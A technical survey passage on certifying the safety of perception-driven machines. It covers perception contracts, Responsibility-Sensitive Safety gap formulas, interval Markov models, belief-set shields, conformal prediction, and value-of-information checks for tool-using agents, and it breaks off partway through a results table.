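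Refinement also showed where the landing system fails. With ordinary ambient light and the sun at certain angles, glare made the runway too bright for the network to find its points. When the ambient light was dimmer, the sun at those angles made up for it and the system worked well. When the researchers widened the range of starting heights from 118–122 m to 100–140 m, the program found a group of starts and conditions that it predicted would lead to failure, and all 30 simulated landings from that group failed.

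As before, margins kept the 30 landings safe even though some premises were false. About 410 of roughly 30,000 estimates fell outside the contract, or nearly 14 per landing, and one aircraft left the region the program had computed for it. Thirty successes are also compatible with a failure rate of almost one in ten. The contract was still useful because it separated good conditions from bad ones.

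Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, try to prove guarantees about perception as well. They construct a map from states to images whose outputs they can bound, and use it to compute an outer limit on where the machine can go. They demonstrate the method on benchmark control problems. The guarantee holds only if real images stay within the range of disturbances that the map allows, and someone must still test that assumption.

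### From a reading back to the truth

A machine in use knows its estimate but not its true state, so it can't look up M(x). It needs an *inverse contract*, which gives every state that could have produced the estimate y:

M⁻¹(y) = all x for which y lies in M(x).

For example, if a camera's distance estimates are always within 10 per cent of the true distance, an estimate of 40 m means the true distance is between 36.4 m (40/1.1) and 44.4 m (40/0.9). A cautious controller brakes as if the distance were 36.4 m.

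*Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (Sun, Yang and Mitra, 2023) tests the idea on a real quadcopter that has to find a landing pad by camera. A small neural network, trained on 5,000 measurements, draws an ellipsoid around the pad's likely position. The quadcopter lands only if the ellipsoid fits into a box 10 cm wide and 5 cm high. Otherwise it moves and measures again. It landed safely in 10 of 10 runs, compared with 1 of 10 when the same program treated every estimate as almost exact.

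Under the conditions the network was trained on, the ellipsoid missed the pad's true position in 0.19 per cent of measurements. That figure is only a rough guide, because the researchers describe about 300 measurements per setting, and a single miss in 300 would be 0.33 per cent. They then changed a buffer setting so that the camera image lagged further behind the system that tracks the quadcopter. The network and the landing pad stayed the same, but with this distribution shift the ellipsoid missed the pad, and so the contract failed, in 11.05 per cent of measurements.

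In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) use an inverse contract to correct a car's perception while it drives. For each estimate, a neural network proposes a set of possible true states. The program discards any outside the safe region R, picks the riskiest of the rest, and gives the controller the estimate that perfect perception would have produced in that state. Miao, Darir and Mitra prove that the car stays in R if the set always contains the true state and if any action that is safe in a riskier state is also safe in a less risky one.

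The second condition suits braking, because braking that is early enough for a gap of 30 m is also early enough for a gap of 40 m. It suits steering less well, because offsets of 0.8 m to the left and right are equally far from the lane's centre but call for opposite corrections.

The researchers tested the method in a driving simulator on 54 scenarios, combining three tracks, six kinds of weather and three controllers. The car had to stay in its lane and keep its distance from a car ahead.

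| Perception | Safe scenarios out of 54 |
|---|---|
| Perfect | 54 |
| Real, uncorrected | 9 |
| Real, corrected | 42 |

The correction made 33 of the 45 unsafe scenarios safe (73 per cent), and the car took on average only 2.8 per cent longer to finish those. The researchers chose five of the six kinds of weather to be extreme, so the 45 failures are little guide to ordinary driving. They traced the remaining 12 failures to moments when the true state lay outside the proposed set. On test data, the set contained the true state 91.2 per cent of the time. Nine of the 12 failures occurred with the same controller and none with another, which suggests that a controller's own margins determine whether the car crashes when the true state is outside the set.

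### A bound on how other drivers behave

The simulated cars use a formula from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) to decide when to brake in an emergency. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues developed RSS at the driving-technology company Mobileye. It assumes the worst that other people might do within "reasonable" limits, and aims to guarantee that the car never causes an accident under that assumption. It takes this standard from the legal duty of care. No proof can rule out every accident, because a car boxed in on a motorway can do nothing if another car swerves into it.

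For a car that follows another, suppose the front car brakes at up to B. During a response time ρ, the rear car may still accelerate at up to a, and after that it brakes at b or harder. If the rear car's speed is v_r and the front car's is v_f, the smallest safe gap is

d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B),

or zero if this is negative. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance.

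Take two cars at 25 m/s (90 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s² and b = 4 m/s². If the front car brakes at up to 6 m/s², the gap must be

12.5 + 0.25 + 84.5 − 52.1 ≈ 45 m.

If it can brake at 8 m/s², the last term shrinks to 39.1 m and the gap grows to 58 m.

The proof that the rear car never hits the front one is by induction. Whenever the gap falls below d, the rear car must respond within ρ and then brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. A collision can only happen after the gap becomes unsafe, and the formula allows for the worst the front car may do from that moment. Each unsafe period therefore ends without a collision, and the same argument applies to the next one. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) repeats the proof for this car-following rule in a theorem prover, and derives monitors that measure how well simulated cars agree with the model.

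In *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) found a case that the formula misses. Intel funded the project while testing RSS in its own cars. The original proof assumes that the rear car has the weaker brakes, so that the cars are closest once both have stopped. Suppose a car travelling at 30 m/s that can brake at 8 m/s² comes up behind one travelling at 20 m/s that brakes at 3 m/s². With the same response time and acceleration as before, the formula gives a safe gap of 8.6 m. But the rear car gains 21.3 m on the front car before their speeds match, so they would collide. Koopman and colleagues add a term to the formula for such cases.

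### What a wider bound costs

A larger B is more likely to hold, because fewer cars can brake harder than that, but it also requires a larger gap between cars. The last column below assumes that every car is 5 m long and keeps exactly the required gap.

| Assumed braking of the front car | Required gap | Cars per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 45 m | 1,790 |
| 8 m/s² | 58 m | 1,420 |
| 10 m/s² | 66 m | 1,270 |
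| No limit | 97 m | 880 |

With no limit on how hard the front car may brake, the rear car has to assume that any car ahead could stop instantly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that regulators should set the values, which would make B partly a stipulated premise. A regulation can settle who is to blame, but cars can still brake harder than it allows. If the rear car keeps a 45 m gap and the front car brakes at 8 m/s², the rear car may hit it at about 10 m/s. Under RSS, the front car would be at fault for braking harder than the limit.

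Road conditions widen the range much further. For two cars at 25 m/s, Koopman and colleagues calculate gaps from 1.4 m, where the rear car has far better grip, to 727 m, where the rear car is on ice and the front car is not. A car that always kept the largest gap would be safe but useless. They also reject picking a "worst case" that holds most of the time, because this "simply buries the problem".

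One proposal is to divide road conditions into many small domains, such as "dry and flat" or "icy and steep", each with its own bounds and its own proof. The car estimates which domain it is in and keeps the gap set for that domain. Uncertainty then enters only through the choice of domain. Its proponents concede that this may look like just moving the uncertainty elsewhere, but a designer can at least use a thermometer, a map or a weather report to choose a domain, and can test each domain's worst case on a track.

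### When a reading falls outside the bound

The proof then no longer applies, and the outcome depends on the margins. These were wide enough in the simulated landings but not in the 12 driving scenarios that Miao and colleagues could not make safe.

The machine often cannot tell that a premise of the theorem has failed, because it never sees the true state. The theorem does imply one warning sign, which is that M⁻¹(y) and R don't overlap. The true state lies in both sets as long as the premises hold, so if the sets are disjoint, some premise has failed. But a set in the wrong place, such as one that puts a car 10 m too far ahead, can still overlap with R and give no warning.

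Some errors have no size. In one scene with bad weather, the software doesn't detect the car ahead, so there is no distance estimate for a contract to bound. The designer has to decide separately what the controller should assume when the software detects nothing.

Koopman and colleagues list events that would break RSS's premises, including a boulder that stops the front car dead, brakes that fade from overheating, and a car that swerves away to reveal a much slower one. When conditions leave the current domain, they want the car to switch to a more cautious one, and to stop if none fits. But the switch can come too late if a car keeping a 40 m gap on a dry road meets ice halfway through hard braking, because on ice it would have needed a gap of almost 700 m. They therefore suggest switching before there is any direct evidence of ice, for instance on the approach to a bridge in near-freezing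 weather.

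## Putting probabilities on what the sensors report

Some sensor errors have no useful bound. A robot's camera may misjudge distances by a few centimetres in thousands of frames and then mistake a reflection in a glass door for an open corridor. A bound wide enough to include the reflection would keep the robot from ever moving, and a narrower one would be false. But engineers can measure how often errors of each size occur. A certificate can then state the probability that an action meets its requirement, even when it can't guarantee it.

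Suppose the errors of the robot's range sensor follow a normal distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.2 m, and the robot has no other information about the wall. After a reading of 2.3 m, the true gap is normally distributed around 2.3 m. The robot needs 2 m to brake, which is 1.5 standard deviations less, so the chance that the gap is too short is 6.7 per cent. If the requirement allows one failure in a thousand such decisions, the robot needs a reading of at least 2.62 m. Under the earlier proof, with its error bound of 0.4 m, a reading of 2.4 m is enough for a certificate. But a normal distribution has no largest error, and after a reading of 2.4 m the chance that the gap is too short is still 2.3 per cent.

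The assumption of "no other information" also matters. If a floor plan implies that the wall is equally likely to be at 1.9 m or 2.5 m, the same reading of 2.3 m leaves an 18 per cent chance that the gap is too short. A probabilistic certificate therefore has its own premises about how errors are distributed and what was likely before the reading.

*Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (2026) describes a system that predicts where a person's joints will be and uses measured prediction errors to set the regions a robot arm must avoid. The international standard ISO 13855 instead uses a worst case based on a top speed for every part of the body. The error-based regions had a median volume 7.6 times smaller, and in simulated encounters they still met a target of less than one dangerous failure per million hours. A variant that assumed normally distributed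 errors missed the target. The comparison slightly favoured the standard, because the researchers left out any test data in which somebody moved faster than its top speed.

### Models with a range for each probability

A Markov model describes a system as a set of states, with a probability for each move between them. The probability depends only on the current state, not on how the system got there. In a Markov decision process, it also depends on a choice, which a safety analysis can leave to an imagined opponent. An *interval* Markov decision process gives a range for each probability, such as 2 to 5 per cent, because estimates from data are never exact. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues use such a model to certify systems that steer by camera, in three steps.

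They first build the model from data, a step they call abstraction. They divide the possible states into small tiles, place the system in each tile many times, and count which estimates the perception software returns. A standard formula, the Clopper–Pearson interval, turns each count into a range for the true probability. If the software is right in 180 of 200 trials, for example, the 95 per cent range for its true success rate runs from about 85 to 94 per cent. The controller and the laws of motion are known, so a program can work out which tiles the system may enter next for each estimate.

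The second step is model checking, in which a program searches the model for the combination of probabilities and choices that makes a safe run least likely, and reports the probability of a safe run in that case. If a fatal misreading has a probability of 1 to 3 per cent at each step, the program uses 3 per cent, and the probability that a ten-step run is safe is at least 0.97¹⁰, or about 74 per cent.

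The third step is to validate the old model in a new environment. The engineers collect data there and use Bayes' rule to compute a probability distribution over the error rates. They draw many sets of error rates from this distribution and count how many fall within the old model's ranges. If 78 per cent of the sets fall within these ranges for a given tile, the confidence for that tile is 78 per cent.

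The result is a guarantee with one probability inside another. In the original environment, we can be 95 per cent confident that the data were not misleading and, if they were not, a run is safe with a probability of at least, say, 69 per cent. In a new environment, the confidence from the third step replaces the 95 per cent. The inner probability accounts for chance during a run, but it is valid only if the model is right, and the outer probability is our confidence that it is.

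The outer figure deserves some caution. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a Clopper–Pearson interval cannot prove that something never observed is impossible. An estimate that never occurs in 200 trials may still have a true frequency of up to 1.8 per cent. The algorithm in Peper and colleagues' paper computes ranges only for estimates that occur in the data, so the model may omit a rare and dangerous one. It also divides the permitted error among the estimates within each tile but not among the hundreds of tiles, so a 95 per cent claim about the whole model would need wider ranges.

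### Two case studies and ten shifted environments

In the first case study, a simulated agent has to come within 2 units of a waypoint in fewer than 100 steps without hitting a barricade behind the waypoint. The agent knows its own position but gets only noisy estimates of the waypoint's position. Peper and colleagues divided the area into 576 tiles and collected 200 estimates in each. The model checker guaranteed a 69 per cent chance of success from the corner farthest from the waypoint, and an 84 per cent chance from the nearest of ten starting points.

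They then added a constant offset to the estimates to create ten shifted environments, and ran 1,000 trials in each. The table gives three of the ten, with the unshifted results for comparison.

| Offset | Runs that succeeded | Confidence that the old model still applies |
|---|---|---|
| None (four data sets) | 100% in each | 65% to 78% |
| 2.45 | 50.5% | 0% |
| 2.60 | 26.3% | 0% |
| 3.00 | 2.5% | 0% |

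The confidence was also zero in the other seven, so the method separated the two groups perfectly. These cases were easy, however, because the model guaranteed a success rate of 58 per cent in this comparison and the rate in every shifted environment was clearly below that. Peper and colleagues left out offsets between 0 and 2.45, where an engineer would most need the answer, because they could not establish whether the model still applied there.

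The confidence figures are also medians over all tiles. The theorem requires the new system to fit the model everywhere, but a median of 78 per cent means only that half of the tiles reach that figure. Peper and colleagues chose the median because tiles with little data give very low values, and they say that their theorem applies to the most conservative version of the method.

In the second case study, a simulated car must rock back and forth in a valley to gain enough speed to climb out. A neural network estimates its position from noisy images. For two starting states, the model checker guaranteed a 99.91 per cent probability that the car would reach the top. In both, the car was already close to the top and moving at or near its highest speed. The researchers report no results for the car in shifted environments.

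The guarantee depends strongly on tile size. In a separate trial with the waypoint, tiles 1 unit wide gave a guaranteed success rate of 3.6 per cent, and tiles half as wide gave 99.98 per cent. Large tiles group states that lead to different outcomes, and the model checker bases its guarantee on the worst of those outcomes. Smaller tiles need more data and computing time, and Peper and colleagues name this as the method's main limitation.

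### Acting on a set of beliefs

Model checking takes place before the system runs, while a *shield* works during the run and blocks any proposed action that may be unsafe. Shielding is difficult when the system cannot observe its true state, a situation researchers model as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, assume that engineers know how the machine moves but have to estimate its perception error rates from labelled data, again as ranges.

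A *belief* assigns a probability to each possible true state, given everything the system has observed and done so far. If the error rates were known exactly, Bayes' rule would give a single belief. Because they are known only as ranges, a set of beliefs is consistent with the data. The shield allows an action only if the action is safe with probability at least β under every belief in the set. Here "safe" means that a simpler shield, one that could see the true state, would allow the action.

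Scarbro and Mangal give a small numerical example, which also works for a corridor that is either clear or blocked. Suppose the probability that it is clear lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and the perception software now reports "clear". It does so with a probability of 0.7 to 0.9 if the corridor is clear, and 0.2 to 0.4 if it is blocked. The lowest new probability that the corridor is clear comes from the least favourable values:

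0.4 × 0.7 / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 0.54.

The most favourable values give 0.87. If driving on is safe only in a clear corridor, the shield allows it for β = 0.5 and blocks it for β = 0.6. A shield that used the midpoint of every range would get 0.73 and allow it in both cases.

The exact set of beliefs quickly becomes too complicated to compute, so the shield keeps a lower and an upper limit on the probability of each state. It updates these limits with linear programming, a standard method for finding the largest or smallest value under linear constraints. The limits include every belief in the exact set and some others. The extra beliefs can make the shield block a safe action but not allow an unsafe one.

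The guarantee multiplies over time. Let γ be the lowest probability that the machine stays in the safe region after an action that really was allowed. Each step then keeps it there with a probability of at least βγ, and H steps with at least

(βγ)^H.

This guarantee depends on the training data having given correct ranges, which holds with a chosen confidence. With β = 0.99 and γ = 0.999, a single step is safe with a probability of 98.9 per cent, but the guaranteed probability that 100 steps are all safe is only about 33 per cent. A robot that makes a decision every tenth of a second takes 100 steps in ten seconds. To guarantee 99 per cent over that period, each step would have to be safe with a probability of about 99.99 per cent.

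The bound falls so fast because it assumes that every wrongly admitted action takes the machine out of the safe region, though many such actions do no harm. Scarbro and Mangal compared the bound with simulated runs, 200 for each setting, on two tasks in which γ was 1. In one, an aircraft taxis along a runway for 20 steps, with error rates from a real vision system. In the other, a robot crosses a grid for 25 steps and can distinguish only three kinds of observation among 50 states. With β = 0.95, the bound was 36 per cent for taxiing, where the aircraft avoided failure in 66 per cent of runs, and 28 per cent for the grid, where the robot avoided failure in 94 per cent. These figures count a run as safe even if the shield ended up blocking every action, which happened in 81 per cent of the grid runs.

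The bound is also a poor guide to the best setting. For taxiing, raising β from 0.90 to 0.95 tripled the bound from 12 to 36 per cent, but the measured rate fell from 75 to 66 per cent. With 200 runs per setting, that drop may be due to chance.

The next table compares the shield with three simpler ones. Each uses the setting at which it failed least often. A run is "stuck" if the shield blocks every action.

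| Shield | Taxiing: failed | Stuck | Completed | Grid: failed | Stuck | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set of beliefs | 25.5% | 21.5% | 53% | 5.5% | 80.5% | 14% |
| One belief, from estimated rates | 35.5% | 15.5% | 49% | 16% | 52.5% | 31.5% |
| Latest observation only | 8.5% | 91.5% | 0% | 1% | 99% | 0% |
| List of possible states, without probabilities | 9% | 91% | 0% | 1% | 99% | 0% |

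The two shields with the fewest failures never completed a run. Among the useful ones, the shield using a set of beliefs prevented more failures than the one using a single belief. The single-belief shield completed more runs, including 63 per cent of taxiing runs against 53, and took about 9 microseconds per decision instead of 83 milliseconds. On two larger tasks, the set of beliefs took too long to compute.

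### Ranking a new error among old ones

These models need a description of how the machine moves and a count of errors in every state, but *conformal prediction* needs neither. It uses held-out cases with known true values to build sets that contain the true value of a new case with a chosen probability, called the coverage. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes the most common version, split conformal prediction.

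Suppose the robot's designers have 99 readings with known true distances, which they did not use to build the perception software. They give each reading a *score*, here the amount by which it overstated the distance, and sort the scores. To allow an error rate of 5 per cent, they take the score in position

(99 + 1) × 0.95 = 95,

counting from the smallest. Say that the 95th smallest score is 0.35 m. The robot then subtracts 0.35 m from every new reading. A reading of 2.3 m becomes a gap of at least 1.95 m, which is less than 2 m, so the robot gets no certificate.

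The 95 per cent comes from the new score's rank among 100 scores, the 99 old ones and itself. If nothing distinguishes the new case from the old ones, its score is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks. It therefore has a 95 per cent probability of being among the lowest 95, and so no larger than the 95th smallest old score. In general, with n held-out cases and an error rate α, the designers round (n + 1)(1 − α) up to a whole number and take the held-out score in that position, counting from the smallest.

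The argument requires no assumptions about the shape of the errors or the quality of the software. Angelopoulos and Bates stress that the coverage holds even for a useless model, but the sets then become too large to be useful. Researchers have also adapted the method to certify decisions by software agents with memory.

Strict safety targets need a great deal of data. For an error rate below 1 per cent, the designers would have to take the 100th score, but they have only 99, so they could not rule out any distance. An error rate of one in a million requires at least 999,999 held-out cases.

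The 95 per cent is also an average over the sets of held-out cases that the designers might have drawn. With 99 cases in a set, about one set in 40 gives a true coverage below 90 per cent. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) limits the risk of a bad draw separately, so its guarantee has two probabilities, much like that of Peper and colleagues. This requires assuming that all scores are independent and come from the same distribution.

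*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) proposed a shield that uses conformal sets directly. The perception software returns a set of possible states, and the shield admits only actions that are safe in all of them. Scarbro and Mangal compared this with their own method on the taxiing task, using simulated perception. At its most cautious setting, the conformal shield failed in 12.5 per cent of runs and got stuck in 85.5 per cent. Their method, which uses a set of beliefs, failed in 32 per cent and got stuck in 46 per cent. At its least cautious setting, the conformal shield never got stuck, but 75 per cent of runs failed. The conformal shield uses only the latest set, whereas a belief also draws on earlier observations.

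### When new cases differ from the old ones

The ranking argument assumes only *exchangeability*, which means that the joint distribution of all the scores, old and new, does not depend on their order. If the designers collected their 99 readings in a dry corridor and the robot now drives through fog, the new score is likely to be among the largest, and the 95 per cent guarantee no longer holds.

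Ordinary use can break the premise. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026), a study of two-armed robots, lists changing surroundings, different operators, worn hardware and drifting sensors, and concludes that conformal guarantees "do not strictly hold for deployment data". The certificate can also break the premise, because a robot that brakes more often to keep its new safety margin sees different scenes from the robot that collected the data, and people nearby react to it differently. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* corrects for such changes in behaviour. *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (2026) instead assumes that the robot's actions do not affect the distribution, and recommends a more conservative filter when the robot's inferences about people are poor.

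Scarbro and Mangal separate two kinds of distribution shift. In the first, a new control policy changes which states the machine visits, but not how often its camera misreads the runway position in each state. Error rates counted separately for each state therefore still hold, while a single conformal threshold for all states may not. In the second, a change such as fog alters the error rates themselves. Scarbro and Mangal expect their ranges for these rates to absorb some of that change too, but the ranges account only for the limited amount of data. More data narrow them, which makes the certificate more precise about the old conditions but leaves less room for new ones. With 180 correct readings out of 200, a drop in accuracy to 87 per cent still lies within the range. With 18,000 out of 20,000, the range is 89.6 to 90.4 per cent, which excludes the same drop.

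In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman, Deshmukh and Hota (2026) use a generative model to produce artificial data for environments the robot has not yet encountered, and add a margin for the difference between artificial and real data. In a simulator, their plans stayed safe under several kinds of shift. The guarantee depends on whether the margin is large enough.

### Coverage that is good only on average

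Even if the premise holds, the 95 per cent coverage is an average over all cases. Suppose nine in ten of the surfaces the robot meets are painted walls, where coverage is 98 per cent, and the rest are glass doors, where it is 68 per cent. The average is 0.9 × 98 + 0.1 × 68 = 95 per cent, but in front of a glass door the robot overestimates its safe distance almost one time in three.

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, examine how far coverage guarantees can extend from the average to individual cases. Without assumptions about the distribution, no useful method can guarantee 95 per cent coverage for every case. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) restates the reason, which is that if the features of a case can vary continuously, any method with this guarantee must return trivial sets,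 which exclude almost nothing. Some exact combinations of light, angle and surface never occur in the data, so the data cannot limit the error there.

Designers can instead calibrate separately for groups named beforehand, such as glass doors. Each group then needs its own held-out cases, at least 19 for an error rate of 5 per cent. Only about ten of the original 99 would be glass doors, so designers would need to collect more. The robot also has to recognise a glass door when it meets one, which is another judgement by the same perception software.

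A system that certifies its decisions acts only in cases that pass the test, and its error rate in those cases can be higher than its overall rate. Suppose it acts in 20 per cent of cases, and coverage over all cases is 95 per cent. The 5 per cent of errors could all fall among the cases in which it acts, and then a quarter of its actions would rest on a set that does not contain the true value. This is a practical risk because readings that overstate the distance are the most likely to pass. To learn the error rate of the system's actions, the designers have to measure it on the cases that pass.

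### A warning for test pilots

*Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (Feldman, Harp and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to test flights, in which pilots fly demanding manoeuvres partly to learn how an aircraft behaves. The monitor is meant to tell the pilot to abort a quarter of a second before the aircraft becomes unsafe.

The monitor first uses a linear formula to predict the aircraft's motion a quarter of a second ahead from the last three measurements. It then computes a score for how much closer this prediction is to the nearest stored unsafe example than to the nearest stored safe one. Finally, conformal prediction sets the alert threshold using the scores of flights that became unsafe, so that the share of such flights without a timely alert is at most a rate the user chooses.

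This guarantee limits missed warnings but not false alarms, because the calibration uses only unsafe flights. In the study of two-armed robots, the detector was calibrated only on normal runs, so its guarantee limits false alarms but not missed failures.

All the flights were simulated. Feldman and colleagues used a linear model from members of the US Air Force's test pilot school, with three variables (sideslip, roll rate and yaw rate), and drew the aircraft's unknown properties at random from a fixed range. Every flight used the same manoeuvre, in which the pilot applies the rudder one way for a second and then the other way for a second. A flight counted as unsafe once the sideways acceleration reached 0.5 g. The team built the monitor ten times, each time from 50 unsafe flights and a varying number of safe ones, and tested it on 500 flights.

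The average share of missed warnings stayed below the chosen limit, and the monitor raised few false alarms. Versions without the prediction step did worse. A simpler monitor that compared the predicted sideways acceleration with the 0.5 g limit raised fewer false alarms, but it works only if engineers can write the safety limit as a formula. The stored examples are meant for cases where they can't, such as when the limit depends on a lengthy structural analysis.

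With 50 unsafe flights, the lowest miss rate the method can guarantee is 1 in 51, or about 2 per cent. The guarantee also assumes that the real aircraft is a random draw from the simulated range, so it fails if the aircraft has properties outside that range or behaves in ways that a linear model leaves out. A miss rate of 5 per cent means that the monitor misses the danger in one in 20 unsafe aircraft. In the simulation, an aircraft's properties determine its path through the manoeuvre, so if the monitor misses the danger once, it will miss it every time that aircraft repeats the manoeuvre.

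## Checking a doubtful premise before acting

A bound or a probability describes how good the evidence is, but an agent can often improve the evidence before it acts. The robot can measure the distance to the wall again from another angle, and the family's travel agent can ask the hotel whether the booking still stands. A *probe* is a check like these that uses few resources, has little or no side effect, and helps to settle a premise. Better reasoning can't replace a probe. *Before Agents Decide* (2026) compares an agent to somebody solving a Rubik's cube through a screen that shows one face at a time. However well the solver reasons about the visible face, the next move may depend on stickers they can't see.

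How certain a premise has to be depends on the action that rests on it. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that remembers a shipping address. The user supplied it sixty days ago, nothing contradicts it, and its recorded confidence is 0.72. If the agent is about to send some routine printed documents, it should send them without checking, because a check would be more trouble than an occasional lost envelope. If it is about to ship something valuable, it should confirm the address first, and decline if it can't. The memory is the same in both cases, so no score computed from it alone can give the right answer in both.

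A gate with one fixed standard will therefore get some cases wrong. If it requires near certainty about the address, it blocks the documents, and if it accepts 72 per cent, it lets the valuable item ship on a guess. A probe that takes little effort compared with the possible loss avoids both mistakes, and in most cases the agent can then go ahead.

Even simple checks catch many errors. Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, tested three checks on commands that agents type into a terminal: whether the command is well formed, whether the program exists, and whether it accepts the options given. On 9,930 commands for 482 programs, the checks caught 95.8 per cent of the invalid commands and wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the valid ones, typically in 2.55 milliseconds. The first two checks alone caught half of the invalid commands with no false alarms.

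Althoubi also tested edits to program files. An instruction to replace lines 40 to 52 rests on the premise that nothing has moved since the agent read the file. When the file had shifted by one line, 99.1 per cent of such edits corrupted it without any error message. An edit that quotes the code it replaces includes a check, because it fails if the quoted code isn't there. With strict matching, no such edit changed the wrong part of the file. These checks establish only that an action can run as written, so a well-formed command to delete the wrong folder passes all of them.

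### When a check is worth its cost

Wang and colleagues work out when an agent should act, check or abstain. The premise is false with probability p, and acting on a false premise causes a loss of θ. Abstaining costs κ, a check costs c, and the checker is right with probability r. Suppose p = 0.2, r = 0.9, κ = 1 and c = 0.1. If one unit is €10, a check costs €1 and abstaining costs €10 in delay and somebody's time.

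Without a check, acting has an expected loss of 0.2θ and abstaining costs 1, so the agent should act if θ is below 5.

The checker confirms the premise if the premise is true and the checker is right (0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72), or if the premise is false and the checker is wrong (0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02). It therefore confirms the premise with probability 0.74, and a confirmed premise still has a 2.7 per cent chance of being false (0.02/0.74). It rejects the premise with probability 0.26, and a rejected premise has a 69 per cent chance of being false (0.18/0.26).

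If the agent acts after a confirmation and abstains after a rejection, its expected cost is

0.1 + 0.02θ + 0.26 × 1 = 0.36 + 0.02θ.

The first term is the loss from running the check, the second is the loss from false premises that the checker confirmed, and the third is the loss from abstaining after a rejection. The total is less than 0.2θ, the loss from acting at once, if θ is above 2. It is less than 1, the loss from abstaining at once, if θ is below 32. So the agent should act without checking if θ is below 2, check if θ is between 2 and 32, and abstain without checking if θ is above 32.

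| Loss if the premise is false | Act at once | Check, then choose | Abstain at once | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 1 | Act |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.46 | 1 | Check |
| 10 | 2.00 | 0.56 | 1 | Check |
| 50 | 10.00 | 1.10 | 1 | Abstain |

The check helps most at θ = 5, where the agent would otherwise be indifferent between guessing and refusing. Wang and colleagues prove that there are generally two such thresholds, but the range between them disappears if the check's cost is too high, which in this example means 0.64 or more.

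The upper threshold exists because the checker is fallible. Even after a confirmation, the premise is false 2.7 per cent of the time, which is too great a risk when the potential loss is large enough. A checker that is right 99 per cent of the time raises the threshold from 32 to 347. A perfect checker removes it, as long as the check costs less than (1 − p)κ, which here is 0.8.

### Why some checks are worth nothing

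At θ = 1, the agent should act whatever the checker returns. After a confirmation its expected loss is 0.027, and after a rejection it is 0.69, which is still less than the cost of abstaining. The average over both results is

0.74 × 0.027 + 0.26 × 0.69 = 0.2,

exactly the expected loss without a check. The agent would know more about the address but would do the same thing, so it would have spent 0.1 for nothing. At θ = 50 the agent abstains after either result, and the check is again worthless.

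This principle goes back to Ronald Howard's work on the value of information in the 1960s. It requires a gate to score each check by comparing the best decision after the check with the best decision before it. If the gate instead scored each check by how much it reduced the risk of the proposed action, the average reduction over the possible results would always be zero, because evidence changes what the agent believes without changing the world. After subtracting the time and resources the check uses, every score would be negative, and the gate would never check anything.

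Two checks may be worth making even if neither would be useful alone. At θ = 40, a single confirmation leaves an expected loss of 1.08, so the agent would still abstain. But two independent confirmations reduce the chance of a false premise to 0.3 per cent and the expected loss to 0.12. If the agent makes the second check only when the first confirms the premise, its total expected loss is about 0.60, well below the loss of 1 from abstaining. The checks must be independent, because two queries to the same outdated directory are likely to return the same wrong address.

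### How AMV-Guard chooses its checks

Wang and colleagues used this analysis to build AMV-Guard, a gate that checks only actions that change something outside the agent. A language model and a set of rules drawn from the tools' public specifications list each action's premises, for instance that a contact's phone number is current and that the phone has mobile service. A statistical model then estimates the probability that each remembered fact is wrong, using features such as the fact's age, its source, and how many records support or contradict it.

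The gate assigns a loss to each kind of failure, such as a message to the wrong recipient. It computes the net value of every available check, runs the best one, updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule and repeats the process. If no single check has positive net value, it looks for a useful pair, and if it finds none, it lets the action through or abstains. If a premise is almost certainly false, the gate returns the action to the agent, which may propose another.

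In the main experiment, an action must meet two limits besides passing the cost comparison: its expected loss must be at most 0.5, and the probability of a loss above 0.5 must be at most 5 per cent. With these limits, the gate in the worked example could proceed without a check only up to θ = 0.5, because the 20 per cent chance of a larger loss exceeds the 5 per cent limit. A single confirmation would be enough only up to θ = 18.5, where the remaining expected loss reaches 0.5.

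The gate's performance depends heavily on the probabilities it uses. When Wang and colleagues used the recorded confidence figures directly as probabilities, the gate ran no checks and let through 99 per cent of the proposed actions, most of them harmful. Performance also depends on the search for pairs, which raised the share of safe actions that the gate carried out from 17 to 100 per cent on development data.

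### Results on two simulators

Wang and colleagues tested AMV-Guard in two simulated environments, ToolSandbox, where the agent sends messages and changes phone settings, and AppWorld, a world of apps and people. The next table compares AMV-Guard with three simpler policies. "Fixed checks" uses the same premises and probabilities as AMV-Guard but doesn't revise its choice of checks after each result.

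| Simulator and policy | Cases in which the gate passed a harmful action | Harm end to end | Tasks completed | Proceed rate | Mean cost of checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolSandbox: always proceed | 66.67% | 68.75% | 68.23% | 100% | 0 |
| ToolSandbox: always check | 23.67% | 28.02% | 74.58% | 62.67% | 1.98 |
| ToolSandbox: fixed checks | 0% | 6.82% | 72.34% | 38.83% | 1.84 |
| ToolSandbox: AMV-Guard | 0% | 7.03% | 73.91% | 44.17% | 1.22 |
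| AppWorld: always proceed | 18.95% | 19.50% | 35.50% | 100% | 0 |
| AppWorld: always check | 6.32% | 8.50% | 11.00% | 37.37% | 5.60 |
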